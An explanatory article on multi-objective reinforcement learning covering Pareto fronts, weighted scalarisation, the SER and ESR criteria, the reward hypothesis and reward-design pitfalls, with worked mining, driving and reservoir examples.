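# Learning from several rewards at once: Pareto methods, reward bases and the problem of combining drives

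## What it means to learn from several rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with trial and error. An agent, which may be a program, a robot or (in models of the brain) an animal, tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. In the standard theory, the reward at each step is a single number, but most agents have more than one goal. An animal, for example, needs both food and water. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam whose operator wants to generate power, supply farmers and avoid floods. These aims conflict, since a full reservoir helps the farmers but raises the risk of flooding. Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies agents that get a separate reward for each objective. Its basic difficulty is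 that the agent can still do only one thing at a time, so at some point the separate rewards have to produce a single choice.

### Learning from one reward

The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's state is the charge of its battery, high or low. At each step it picks an action, which can be to search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or (if the battery is low) go back to base and recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can, and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. An example is "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The states, actions, rewards and chances of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process. "Markov"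 means that those chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, not just at the next step. The usual measure of this is the discounted return,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a can on the next step counts in full, a can one step later counts 0.9, and so on. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Value and reward can come far apart. Going back to base earns the robot nothing, but it leads to a full battery, and from there the robot can search without any danger of running flat.

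The agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them from experience. The most important method for doing so is temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent adjusts its estimate V for the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new state, r is the reward received in moving between them, and α (alpha) is a step size between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the estimates change. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward the agent received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before.

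Sutton and Barto explain the update with a drive home from work, in which minutes take the place of rewards and there is no discounting. A commuter leaves the office expecting a drive of 30 minutes. Five minutes later the commuter reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and expects another 35 minutes. The prediction error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes. With a step size of one half, the estimate for "leaving the office" immediately goes up from 30 to 35. The highway is clear, and after 15 more minutes the commuter reaches the exit and expects only 15 to go. The error is 15 + 15 − 35 = −5, so the estimate for "at the car, in the rain" comes down to 32.5. The drive takes 43 minutes in the end, but the commuter made both updates before getting home. Learning one guess from another works at least in the simple case where the agent keeps a table with one entry per state. In that case, the estimates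 for a fixed policy converge to the true values if the step size shrinks in a suitable way.

To choose actions, it helps to have a value for each action in each state, Q(s, a). Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, learns these with almost the same update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The "max" runs over all actions a′ available in the new state, so the update is calculated as if the agent will always take the action it currently rates highest from the next step on. Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means that it learns the value of the best behaviour while the agent follows another. In Sutton and Barto's example of a grid world with a cliff, Q-learning learned the values of the short path along the edge, although the agent acted at random one time in ten and so sometimes fell off. Sarsa, an on-policy method, replaces the max with the value of the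 action that the agent actually takes next. In the same example, it learned the value of the behaviour the agent followed, including the random moves, and settled on a longer path away from the edge.

All of this is still relevant. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deep Q-networks replace the table of values with a neural network but keep the temporal-difference target.

### From a number to a list

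The −3 in the soda-can example reflects the designer's judgement, made before the robot had learned anything, that one rescue is as bad as three cans are good. The designer could instead give the robot a vector reward at each step, which is a list with separate numbers for cans and rescues, such as (1, 0) for a can and (0, −1) for a rescue.

A multi-objective Markov decision process is a Markov decision process whose reward is a vector. Hayes and colleagues write it as ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, **R**⟩, where the symbols stand for the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor, starting-state probabilities and reward function. Only the reward function differs from the ordinary case, because it returns at least two numbers, one for each objective. The value of a policy is therefore also a vector, with one expected discounted return per objective.

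Ordinary reinforcement learning depends on being able to compare any two policies from a given starting point. Single-number values make this possible, because either one policy has the higher value or the two tie. If values are lists, one policy may be ahead on the first objective and behind on the second, and then neither is simply better. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The max in Q-learning has the same problem. It selects the largest of several values, but neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) is larger than the other. To choose between them, an agent needs further information about how the objectives compare.

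### An example with four policies

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, illustrate the problem with a mining company that can dig for two minerals. Here is a version with round numbers. The company has four policies to choose from, and the value of each is the number of tonnes it can expect per season of the first and the second mineral:

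- A: (10, 0), a site with only the first mineral
- B: (0, 10), a site with only the second
- C: (4, 4), a site with both, but less in total
- D: (3, 3), a poorer site of the same kind

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. C dominates D, so nobody who would like more of either mineral has a reason to pick D. None of A, B and C dominates either of the others. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, here A, B and C. Finding it rules out D but doesn't determine which of the remaining three to choose.

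To choose a policy, the company has to decide how much each mineral counts, for example by using market prices. Let the weights w₁ and w₂ be the relative prices of the two minerals, both non-negative and adding up to 1. Linear scalarisation scores each policy by the weighted sum of its values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. If the first mineral sells for four times as much as the second, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the scores are 8 for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 3 for D, so the company should choose A. If the prices swap, it should choose B.

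It should never choose C, whatever the prices. A scores 10w₁ and B scores 10w₂. Since the weights add up to 1, at least one is 0.5 or more, so either A or B always scores at least 5, while C always scores 4. On a graph with one mineral on each axis, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and weighted sums can only select points on or beyond such lines. If C yielded (6, 6), it would be the best choice for any w₁ between 0.4 and 0.6.

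A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible weighted sum of the rewards. In this example, A and B form such a set. It is smaller than the Pareto front and so easier to compute, but it leaves out C.

Whether that is a loss depends on what the company wants. Its owner might have two clients who each buy a different mineral, and might prefer to keep both partly happy. That preference is rational, but no pair of weights expresses it. The owner needs a more general utility function, which is any rule, linear or not, that turns a list of outcomes into one number measuring how good they are for the user. One such rule takes the smaller of the two amounts, which gives C a score of 4, D a score of 3, and A and B a score of 0. Provided that more of an objective never lowers the utility, the Pareto front always contains a best policy, whereas a convex coverage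 set guarantees this only for weighted sums. This difference matters in practice because weighted sums are widely used. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many recent methods rely on linear scalarisation, including some presented as population search or constrained optimisation.

### Flipping a coin

The company can still beat C by flipping a coin at the start of each season and following A on heads and B on tails. Its average is then (5, 5), which is better than C on both rewards. With a single reward, by contrast, some policy without randomness is always among the best. When policies can randomise, the achievable values in any finite problem form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents, as *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes. C lies in a dent that randomising fills. If the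 company cares about averages and does not mind the coin, C is no longer on the Pareto front, and Roijers and colleagues show that mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set are then sufficient.

But no single season yields (5, 5). Each one yields (10, 0) or (0, 10), so one of the two clients gets nothing. Suppose the owner judges by the smaller of the two amounts. Applied to the average, that rule gives the coin flip a 5 and C a 4, so the coin flip wins. But C wins if the rule is applied to each season separately, because the coin flip then gets a 0 every time. Whether the average or the single season matters depends on the user rather than the mine. The literature calls averaging first "scalarised expected returns" (SER) and scoring each season first "expected scalarised returns" (ESR).

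The same result holds without zeros. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) works through nearly the same case with outcomes (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Its utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two rewards, which penalizes imbalance less harshly than the minimum does. Again, no weighted sum ranks the middle option first. A coin flip between the outer two beats it by log 25 to log 16 if the rewards are averaged before the utility is applied, but loses by log 9 to log 16 if each run is scored separately and the scores are averaged.

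The gamble is also sometimes unacceptable, however good the average looks. Roijers and colleagues give the example of doctors, who can't reasonably choose a patient's treatment at random. Hayes and colleagues describe a dam whose policy includes some chance of opening the gates and draining the whole reservoir towards the town below. The mining company might do better to alternate, with A one season and B the next. That involves no chance, but it requires a policy that keeps track of time, and one client still has to wait.

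### When to combine the rewards, and how

So the list of values does not settle what the company should do, even if every value is exactly right. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue that it also needs a utility function and a decision about the point at which to apply it. Researchers disagree about where these should come from, how early the agent needs them, and when and by what rule to combine the rewards.

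One approach is to combine the rewards into a single number before learning starts. It rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one such number. Hayes and colleagues prefer to have the agent learn a set of policies with different trade-offs, so that the user can compare them before choosing one. For animals, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose in *Reward Bases* that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food or water, and adds these values when it acts, weighted by current need. The remaining approach is to restrict trade-offs between rewards by using priorities, limits or set-points. With a limit, for example, a policy that breaks it is worse than any policy that keeps it, no matter how well it does on everything else.

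## Combining the rewards into one number before learning

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, put forward in 2004, holds that a single number is enough to represent "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", so no goal needs a list of numbers. Sutton responded to a 2015 talk on multi-objective learning by saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post by the researchers who gave the talk and who disagree with him.

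The hypothesis allows an agent to care about many things, as long as they all count towards one total. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha gives the example of an athlete who puts up with pain in training to reach a later goal. The pain counts against training, but the total can still be higher if the athlete trains.

A lot hangs on whether this is right. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, pair it with a remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are true, a good enough method for maximising reward is all that artificial intelligence needs. (The same paper works out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds.)

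### The argument of "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) also claim that an agent which maximises a single reward in a rich enough environment will develop perception, language, social skills and the other abilities we call intelligence. Their claim requires a single number to be flexible, and they list things it can represent, including weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

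The soda-can robot's reward, with 1 for a can and −3 for a rescue, is already a weighted combination. The discount factor can set trade-offs over time. For example, an agent might choose between a reward of 5 now and a reward of 10 ten steps later. The later reward is worth about 3.5 with γ = 0.9, so the agent takes the 5, but about 9 with γ = 0.99, so the agent waits.

A designer can change how an agent treats risk by applying a nonlinear function to the reward. Suppose an agent can take 36 dollars for certain or flip a coin for 100 dollars or nothing. If the reward is the number of dollars, the coin flip has the higher expected reward, 50 against 36. If the reward is the square root of the number of dollars, the certain option has the higher expected reward, 6 against 5, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the 36 dollars.

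So the rewards can be combined into one number without using a weighted sum. The mining company's owner, who wanted both clients partly happy every season, could give the agent a single reward at the end of each season, equal to the smaller of the two tonnages. The agent would then prefer the mixed site C to the coin flip, as the owner does. The agent's state has to include the tonnes mined so far, but this is otherwise an ordinary problem with a scalar reward.

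Silver and colleagues also argue that a solution to the general problem covers all the special cases, whereas a solution to one special case rarely carries over to others. They class multi-objective and risk-sensitive learning as special cases. Their best example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero's only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, at the end of the game. It learned to balance attack against defence, and influence against territory, without being told how much each was worth.

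AlphaZero shows that an agent can find the right balance between attack and defence once it has a final score. Both are means of winning, so the rules of Go determine how much each should count. Nothing similar determines how many minutes of a journey are worth a given risk of a crash. AlphaZero therefore does not show where the score comes from when people want several things for their own sake. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) also disputes the point about generality, since a single number is a list of length one.

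### The agent has to choose something

A simpler argument for a common scale starts from the fact that an agent can do only one thing at a time. If its choices are consistent, so that whenever it picks a over b and b over c it also picks a over c, then its options form a ranking. We can number the options in a finite ranking so that the agent always picks the one with the highest number. A car that drives at 100 kilometres an hour rather than 90 trades safety for time even if its designer never set weights for them, but without weights, nobody has examined that trade-off.

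I think most people on the other side would accept this. But the argument shows only that the agent must combine its objectives by the time it acts, which may be long after it has finished learning. Also, numbers that rank the actions in one state don't necessarily give rewards that can be added up over time.

### How a weighted sum makes the problem ordinary

The case for combining the rewards early is mostly practical. Take the robot's vector rewards, (1, 0) for a can and (0, −1) for a rescue, and give cans a weight of 1 and rescues a weight of 3. (Only the ratio matters, so the weights need not add up to 1.) At every step, the designer replaces the vector with the single number

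r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

which gives back the familiar 1 and −3.

Suppose the robot finds a can, then another, and then runs flat. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for cans and −0.81 for rescues. Weighting these two totals gives 1.9 − 3 × 0.81 = −0.53. Weighting each step first and then adding up gives 1 + 0.9 − 3 × 0.81, which is the same number. It always will be, because a discounted return is itself a sum, and it makes no difference in which order one adds. Averages over many runs behave in the same way, so for any policy

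value under the combined reward = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

The best policy for the combined reward is therefore the one with the highest weighted sum of values. The states, actions and transition probabilities are unchanged, and the new reward depends on the same things as the old one, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. The max in Q-learning can compare single numbers again, the usual convergence results apply, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, and one training run is enough to look for it. A designer can use any existing algorithm as it is, which probably explains much of the method's popularity, including in the training of language models.

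Combining the rewards at each step before learning depends on adding them, and it can fail if the smaller reward is taken instead. For example, if the rewards on two successive steps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with no discounting, each reward totals 1, so the smaller total is 1. But the smaller reward on each step is 0, and these also add up to 0. The mine's owner therefore has to wait until the end of the season to pay.

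### How designers find the weights

All of this assumes the weights are known. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and asked some of the researchers how they had designed their rewards. The eight teams that explained their process had all written a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

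Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its journey with one that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate totals for nine of the published rewards, and seven gave the crash the higher total. For example, if a car earns 1 for each metre of progress and loses 100 for a collision, crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route scores 400, while staying parked scores 0.

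Another of their checks converts weights into a tolerance for risk. Suppose a completed trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −90. Driving beats parking if

10p − 90(1 − p) > 0

where p is the chance of arriving safely. This works out as p > 0.9, so these weights accept almost one crash in every ten trips. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where this hardly matters.)

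Presumably none of the designers thinks crashes are so unimportant. They more likely chose the weight partly to help the agent learn. An agent that can barely steer will crash on most trips, so if the penalty is high, it learns that staying parked earns more reward than driving. A low penalty keeps it practising but understates how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

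Tuning the weights is also slow. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a craft has to land between two flags. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better attempt. After each change of weights, they saw each clip's new total reward. Five participants got no other feedback. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad in 20% of test landings. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents succeeded 63% of the time. With groups this small, the size of the difference is very uncertain, but both groups clearly needed many adjustments.

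This was a quick version of the task. Nobody trained an agent between adjustments because that would have taken too long. Designers usually do train an agent after each adjustment, so fifty adjustments can mean fifty training runs. One run is enough only if the designer already knows the right weights. Hayes and colleagues object that designers have to commit to a trade-off before they can see which ones are available.

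Researchers have automated parts of the loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes AutoRL, which tunes the components of a reward on a large scale, and Eureka, in which a language model writes candidate rewards and revises them based on how the trained policies perform. A person still has to decide which candidates are worth training on and how to judge the resulting behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues instead fit the reward directly to an expert's preferences between clips of behaviour.

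*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used a language model to write rewards for a racing game. Nearly all of these rewards, even the poor ones, could be reweighted to correlate almost perfectly with a reward that worked well, but tuning the weights was not always enough.

### Units and frequency

Combining rewards is difficult partly because a reward's influence on behaviour depends on how often the agent receives it, as well as on its weight. Suppose a robot gets 10 for reaching a goal 100 steps away and loses 1 per step for energy. It can also stay where it is, for a total of 0. Without discounting, the trip is worth 10 − 100 = −90, so the robot stays where it is, even though the reward for the goal is ten times the energy penalty for a step.

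The designer halves the energy cost, and then halves it again:

| Cost per step | Value of the trip | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −90 | stays |
| 0.5 | −40 | stays |
| 0.25 | −15 | stays |
| 0.125 | −2.5 | stays |
| 0.0625 | 3.75 | goes |

Halving the penalty three times leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, but the fourth halving takes the penalty below the threshold of 0.1 and the behaviour changes abruptly. A designer who watches only the behaviour can't tell how close the threshold is. The mining company's choice between sites A and B flips just as abruptly when the weights pass 0.5.

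The threshold also moves with choices that seem unrelated to the robot's priorities. If the control software makes decisions twice as often, the same trip takes 200 steps and the total energy penalty doubles, unless the designer halves the penalty per step. Recording energy in joules rather than kilojoules multiplies the penalty by a thousand. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value of the distant goal shrinks to about 3.7, the hundred penalties of 1 shrink to a total of about 63, and the threshold drops from 0.1 to about 0.058. The robot in the last row of the table would then stay at home after all. Equal weights aren't a safe default. In Lunar Lander, the standard weights differ enormously in scale, and Muslimani and colleagues note that uniform weights don't work.

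*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, found that distance weights ranging over three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference when the reward included no penalty for effort. When there was an effort penalty, weighting it too heavily made the simulated person fail the task. In a tracking task, where the agent could earn a bonus many times per trial, smaller bonus weights worked better, and the researchers suspect that this was because the bonuses added up. But any bonus weight from 0.125 to 1 gave good results, and they conclude that a fairly wide range of weights will work if the designer follows a few basic principles. When choosing weights, it helps to compare total rewards over a whole run, as Knox and colleagues do with their journeys, rather than rewards on single steps.

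### When the rewards share a unit

The problem of weights largely disappears if every objective already comes in the same unit. A trading program's gains, losses and fees are all sums of money, so the designer can add them. The same is true for the mining company if it cares only about revenue. Knox and colleagues note that researchers already use rewards in a currency for stock trading and tax collection, and they suggest trying this for self-driving cars.

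Government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, using a figure called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. At that rate, cutting one person's risk of death by one in a million is worth $11.60, which a designer can weigh against fuel and time.

Other objectives are hard to convert to a common unit. The penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, hours in court and sometimes prison, with no obvious exchange rate between them. Sometimes the problem is what the designer measures. Knox and colleagues consider a car that always stops exactly halfway to the destination, and another that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both make the same average progress, so they would earn the same average reward at any price per kilometre, but the researchers would much rather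 use the second.

Even where prices exist, they change. A new price for petrol or electricity changes the right weight on fuel, so a policy trained on last month's price may no longer be the best one. An agent that learned only from the combined reward has no separate record of how much fuel each policy uses, so the designer may have to retrain it.

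## Learning many policies and choosing later

A designer who has to retrain an agent whenever fuel prices change might do better to train it for many prices at once. Hayes and colleagues recommend something like this in their practical guide (preprint 2021, journal version 2022), except when users can state their exact preferences in advance.

### Five objections to fixing the reward first

The guide starts from the trial-and-error routine that the self-driving teams followed. Hayes and colleagues object that this search is partly blind, because an engineer who stops at the first acceptable behaviour has tried only a few weightings and may have missed a much better policy. In the journal version, they add that the discarded attempts use data and computing time that researchers rarely report in papers, so learning a whole set of policies from the start may use less of both overall.

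They also object that engineers end up making other people's decisions. An engineer who sets the reward weights for a dam decides how much flooding a town should accept in return for electricity, which is a decision for the government. The engineer also can't be sure what effect the weights will have, since doubling the reward for power doesn't necessarily double the power generated.

Keeping separate values also helps an agent explain its choices. Suppose a robot breaks a vase and is asked why it didn't swerve. An agent that learned from a single number can answer only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. An agent with separate values could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner might reply that the robot overestimates this risk, which would be an error in its values, or that it gives too much weight to a small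 bump that wouldn't harm the dog, which would be an error in its utility function. This is a good reason to keep the values separate, but an agent can do that while learning only one policy.

The last two objections are that some preferences, like the mine owner's wish to keep both clients partly happy, cannot be expressed as a weighted sum, and that preferences change. A government that orders submarines today may wait more than ten years for them, and by then a new government may want something else. An agent that already has a suitable set of policies can switch at once, whereas one with a single policy behaves badly while it relearns.

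Hayes and colleagues' main evidence that this matters in practice comes from wet clutches, whose plates run in oil. A controller has to move a piston so that the clutch engages quickly but smoothly. In 2012, Van Vaerenbergh and others trained a controller with a scalar reward that covered both aims implicitly, and got acceptable results. In *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013) tried several ways of combining the objectives on the same problem, with a simple search over their settings. According to Hayes and colleagues, some of the resulting policies were better than the earlier ones. But Brys and colleagues still combined the objectives into one number before each training run, so the case is better evidence for the complaint about blind tuning than for having agents learn from vectors.

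### Starting from the user

Early research on several objectives mostly aimed to find the whole Pareto front. That has a real advantage, because nobody has to ask users what they want. But the front can be very large, and many of its policies may be of no interest to the user. Hayes and colleagues prefer what they call the utility-based approach, which has five steps:

1. Gather all the available information about the user's utility function.
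2. Decide whether the policy may act at random.
3. Work out from these answers which policies the agent has to find.
4. Choose or design an algorithm that finds them.
5. If there is more than one, design a way for the user to choose.

If the mining company sells both minerals on the open market, for example, its utility is a weighted sum, and the agent needs to find only A and B. The agent has to find the whole Pareto front if the company can say nothing about its preferences and rules out random policies.

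The fifth step can be hard because a user can look through a handful of policies, but not thousands that differ on ten objectives. One solution is to ask the user to compare pairs of outcomes, then fit a utility function to the answers, as Zintgraf and others did in 2018 for a traffic problem with 11 objectives. The journal version describes the clear presentation of large sets as an open question.

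### Six scenarios and the policies they need

How much the agent has to learn depends on when the user's preferences become clear. One policy is enough if the user can state them in advance (the "known utility function" scenario) or if the agent asks the user questions while it learns ("interactive decision support"). For example, a traveller who can't assign a number to comfort might still be able to rank a few possible journeys when asked.

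The other four scenarios call for a set of policies. In the "unknown utility function" scenario, the formula becomes available only after training, for example once market prices are known. In "decision support" there is never a formula, and the users choose directly, as when a local council looks at the options for its reservoir and picks one. In the "dynamic utility function" scenario, the agent switches policies as preferences change. "Review and adjust" lets users revise their choice and even the list of objectives. A city that treats pollution as one objective might find that its traffic lights concentrate fumes around a school, and add a separate objective for places like that.

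Hayes and colleagues ask three questions to work out what the agent has to find: whether the user needs one policy or several, whether the utility function is linear, and whether policies may act at random. In the table below, a "fixed" policy depends only on the current state, while one "with memory" can also depend on the time or past rewards. The fixed policies do not act at random.

| Utility function | Random policies | One policy needed | Several policies needed |
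|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Allowed or not | One fixed policy | Convex coverage set of fixed policies |
| Non-linear | Not allowed | One policy with memory | Pareto coverage set of policies with memory |
| Non-linear | Allowed | A random mixture of fixed policies | Convex coverage set of fixed policies, to be mixed |

A Pareto coverage set keeps one policy for each combination of values on the Pareto front. The last row shows that randomness can save work, because a mining company that accepts coin flips and cares only about averages doesn't need C.

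### Averages or single runs

Let **G** be the list of discounted returns from one run of a policy, E the average over many runs, and u the utility function. The two criteria are

SER: u(E[**G**])

ESR: E[u(**G**)]

With a linear u they always agree. With the mine owner's utility function, which takes the smaller of the two tonnages, they don't:

| Policy | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0 | 0 |
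| Coin flip between A and B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

An owner who judges each season separately needs policy C, but the convex coverage set leaves it out. The last row of the guide's table therefore does not hold under ESR.

Hayes and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use SER if the user will run the policy many times and cares about the average, and ESR if each run matters by itself. In their example of a commuter, an early arrival on Monday can make up for a late one on Tuesday if the employer is flexible, but not if the employer fines every late arrival. ESR also suits a patient who will have a treatment only once and so cares about that one outcome rather than the average across patients.

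ESR also depends on what counts as a run. Suppose the mine's clients settle their accounts every two seasons instead of every season. Alternating between A and B yields (10, 10) per run and scores 10, while two seasons of C yield (8, 8) and score 8. Choosing between A and B by coin flip each season produces both minerals only half the time, so it scores 5 on average.

### Why the agent needs a memory

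Methods such as Q-learning rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An agent using this equation can ignore the rewards it has already received when choosing an action, because they add the same amount to every option.

That isn't true when the utility function is nonlinear. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give a two-step example in which utility is again the smaller of two totals. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. On the second step, the agent chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). It should pick the one it didn't get on the first step, for a total of (4, 4) and a utility of 4.

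An agent that looks only at the future can't see this. Either choice taken alone has a utility of min(4, 0) = 0, so the two seem equally bad. In general,

max E[u(past + future)] ≠ u(past) + max E[u(future)]

and here the left side is 4 and the right side is 0. Any policy that ignores the past picks wrongly half the time and has an ESR score of 2.

Under ESR, the remedy is to add the total of past rewards to the state, like the mining agent's running total of tonnes. "Second step, holding (4, 0)" and "second step, holding (0, 4)" are then different states, and the agent can learn a different action for each. Kim and colleagues show how to turn the result into an ordinary problem with a scalar reward. At each step, they pay the agent the change in utility that its latest reward brings about:

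u(past + new reward) − u(past)

In the example, the first step gives a scalar reward of 0 because the smaller total is still 0. The right choice on the second step raises the smaller total from 0 to 4, so it gives a scalar reward of 4. Over a whole run without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the scalar rewards add up to the utility of the run. Existing methods then work with only minor changes, which weakens the guide's objection about preferences that no weighted sum captures, at least where the user knows the utility function and cares about single runs. However, the problem becomes larger. Past rewards can usually add up to any total in a continuous range, so even a task with a few states can turn into one with infinitely many.

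Memory alone does not solve the problem under SER. Suppose chance sends a mining crew to a western or an eastern site, where it can dig 10 tonnes of either of two minerals. The best plan under SER is to dig for the first mineral in the west and the second in the east, for an average of (5, 5). But the right choice in the west depends on what the crew would have done in the east, where it never went. Its past rewards are (0, 0) at both sites, so remembering them doesn't help. Bryce and others pointed out in 2007 that, with random transitions, an agent that maximises SER has to plan for all of the states together instead of deciding state by state.

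### The reservoir, step by step

Hayes and colleagues illustrate their approach with a simplified dam. The state is the amount of water in the reservoir, and the action is how much to release. Rain refills the reservoir unpredictably. One reward penalises flooding upstream and the other penalises failure to meet the demand for water. The average inflow is less than demand, so the two aims conflict.

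In the first step, they assume only that the people in charge want less flooding and fewer shortages. In the second, they rule out random policies because of the danger to the town below. They choose SER because the dam operates every day. For possibly non-linear utilities and no randomness, the table lists a Pareto coverage set of policies with memory.

They approximate the Pareto front with an evolutionary algorithm that samples 50 small neural networks at a time, runs each ten times, and shifts the sampling towards networks that are undominated and differ from one another. After 30 rounds, 11 of the 50 policies were undominated and 48 were reasonably close to the front.

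For comparison, they ran a single-objective version of the algorithm 30 times, with random weights each time. Most of the resulting policies scored about −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for water demand, so the 30 runs gave the user little choice. The multi-objective algorithm produced a wider spread from one run, which Hayes and colleagues credit to its preference for policies that differ. The weights may also be part of the reason, since evenly spread weights need not lead to evenly spread behaviour, as with the robot that stayed at home through three cuts in its energy penalty. We can't tell from one small simulation how large the advantage would be on other problems.

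The worked example ends with the set of policies, and the people in charge then choose one. Hayes and colleagues advise retesting every policy before showing it to them, because the values an agent learns are estimates and may be biased. If an estimate is wrong, they may pass over the policy that suits them best, and the one they pick may perform worse than expected.

The choice of SER is open to question because a policy with an acceptable average could still do very badly in one wet year. Ruling out random policies does not prevent this, since the rain remains unpredictable. Like the patient, residents whose houses flood that year would benefit little from a good average.

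### Work on ESR since the guide

Hayes and colleagues called ESR "extensively understudied" and noted that nobody had defined a coverage set for it. The 2022 journal version repeats this, although *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) had already proposed such a set, along with an algorithm that learns it in problems with a single decision. Average values are not enough to find this set. The coin flip's average of (5, 5) dominates C's (4, 4), so a method that compares averages would discard C, even though the owner wants C. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) explains that the agent has to keep the whole distribution of outcomes for each policy. The agent must then compare those distributions instead of the averages.

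Much of the work from 2026 is about using ESR in practice. Kim and colleagues developed the first method that learns under ESR from recorded behaviour alone. Their framework can also apply one utility function before averaging and another after. For the mine, it could score each client's satisfaction each season, average each client's scores over many seasons, and then apply a second function that favours a balance between the two clients. SER and ESR are both special cases of this approach.

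Vamplew and Foale point out a practical drawback that earlier researchers had missed. An agent whose state includes past rewards needs rewards for as long as it operates, whereas an ordinary agent needs them only while it learns. This is no problem in a video game, but researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle liquids may measure the reward with thermal cameras and motion sensors that won't be available after training.

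A model that predicts the rewards can't fully replace them, because it can't identify which random outcome occurred. In the two-step example, it would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), every time. The agent would then have no information about which reward it was missing, and its score would drop from 4 to 2. It should therefore take a route that always gives (3, 3) if one is available, although the uncertain route is better when the rewards are visible. Vamplew and Foale conclude that if rewards won't be available after training, the agent should use the predicted ones during training too.

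ESR also cannot express everything a user might want. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that it covers only goals that amount to an average of scores for single runs. Suppose the mine's owner cares only that output is the same every season, whatever its level. A steady 4 tonnes and a steady 6 tonnes would then need the same score, as would every other amount, so an erratic mine would score as well as a steady one.

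A user may also care about both averages and single runs. Mertens and colleagues illustrate this with three workers who share three jobs involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day is harmful, so the utility function has to be applied at every step. A moderate total over a month is also harmful, which calls for applying it to each run (ESR), as is a high average over several months, which calls for applying it to the average run (SER). More skilled workers absorb less, and harm rises steeply around 25 units a day or 400 a month.

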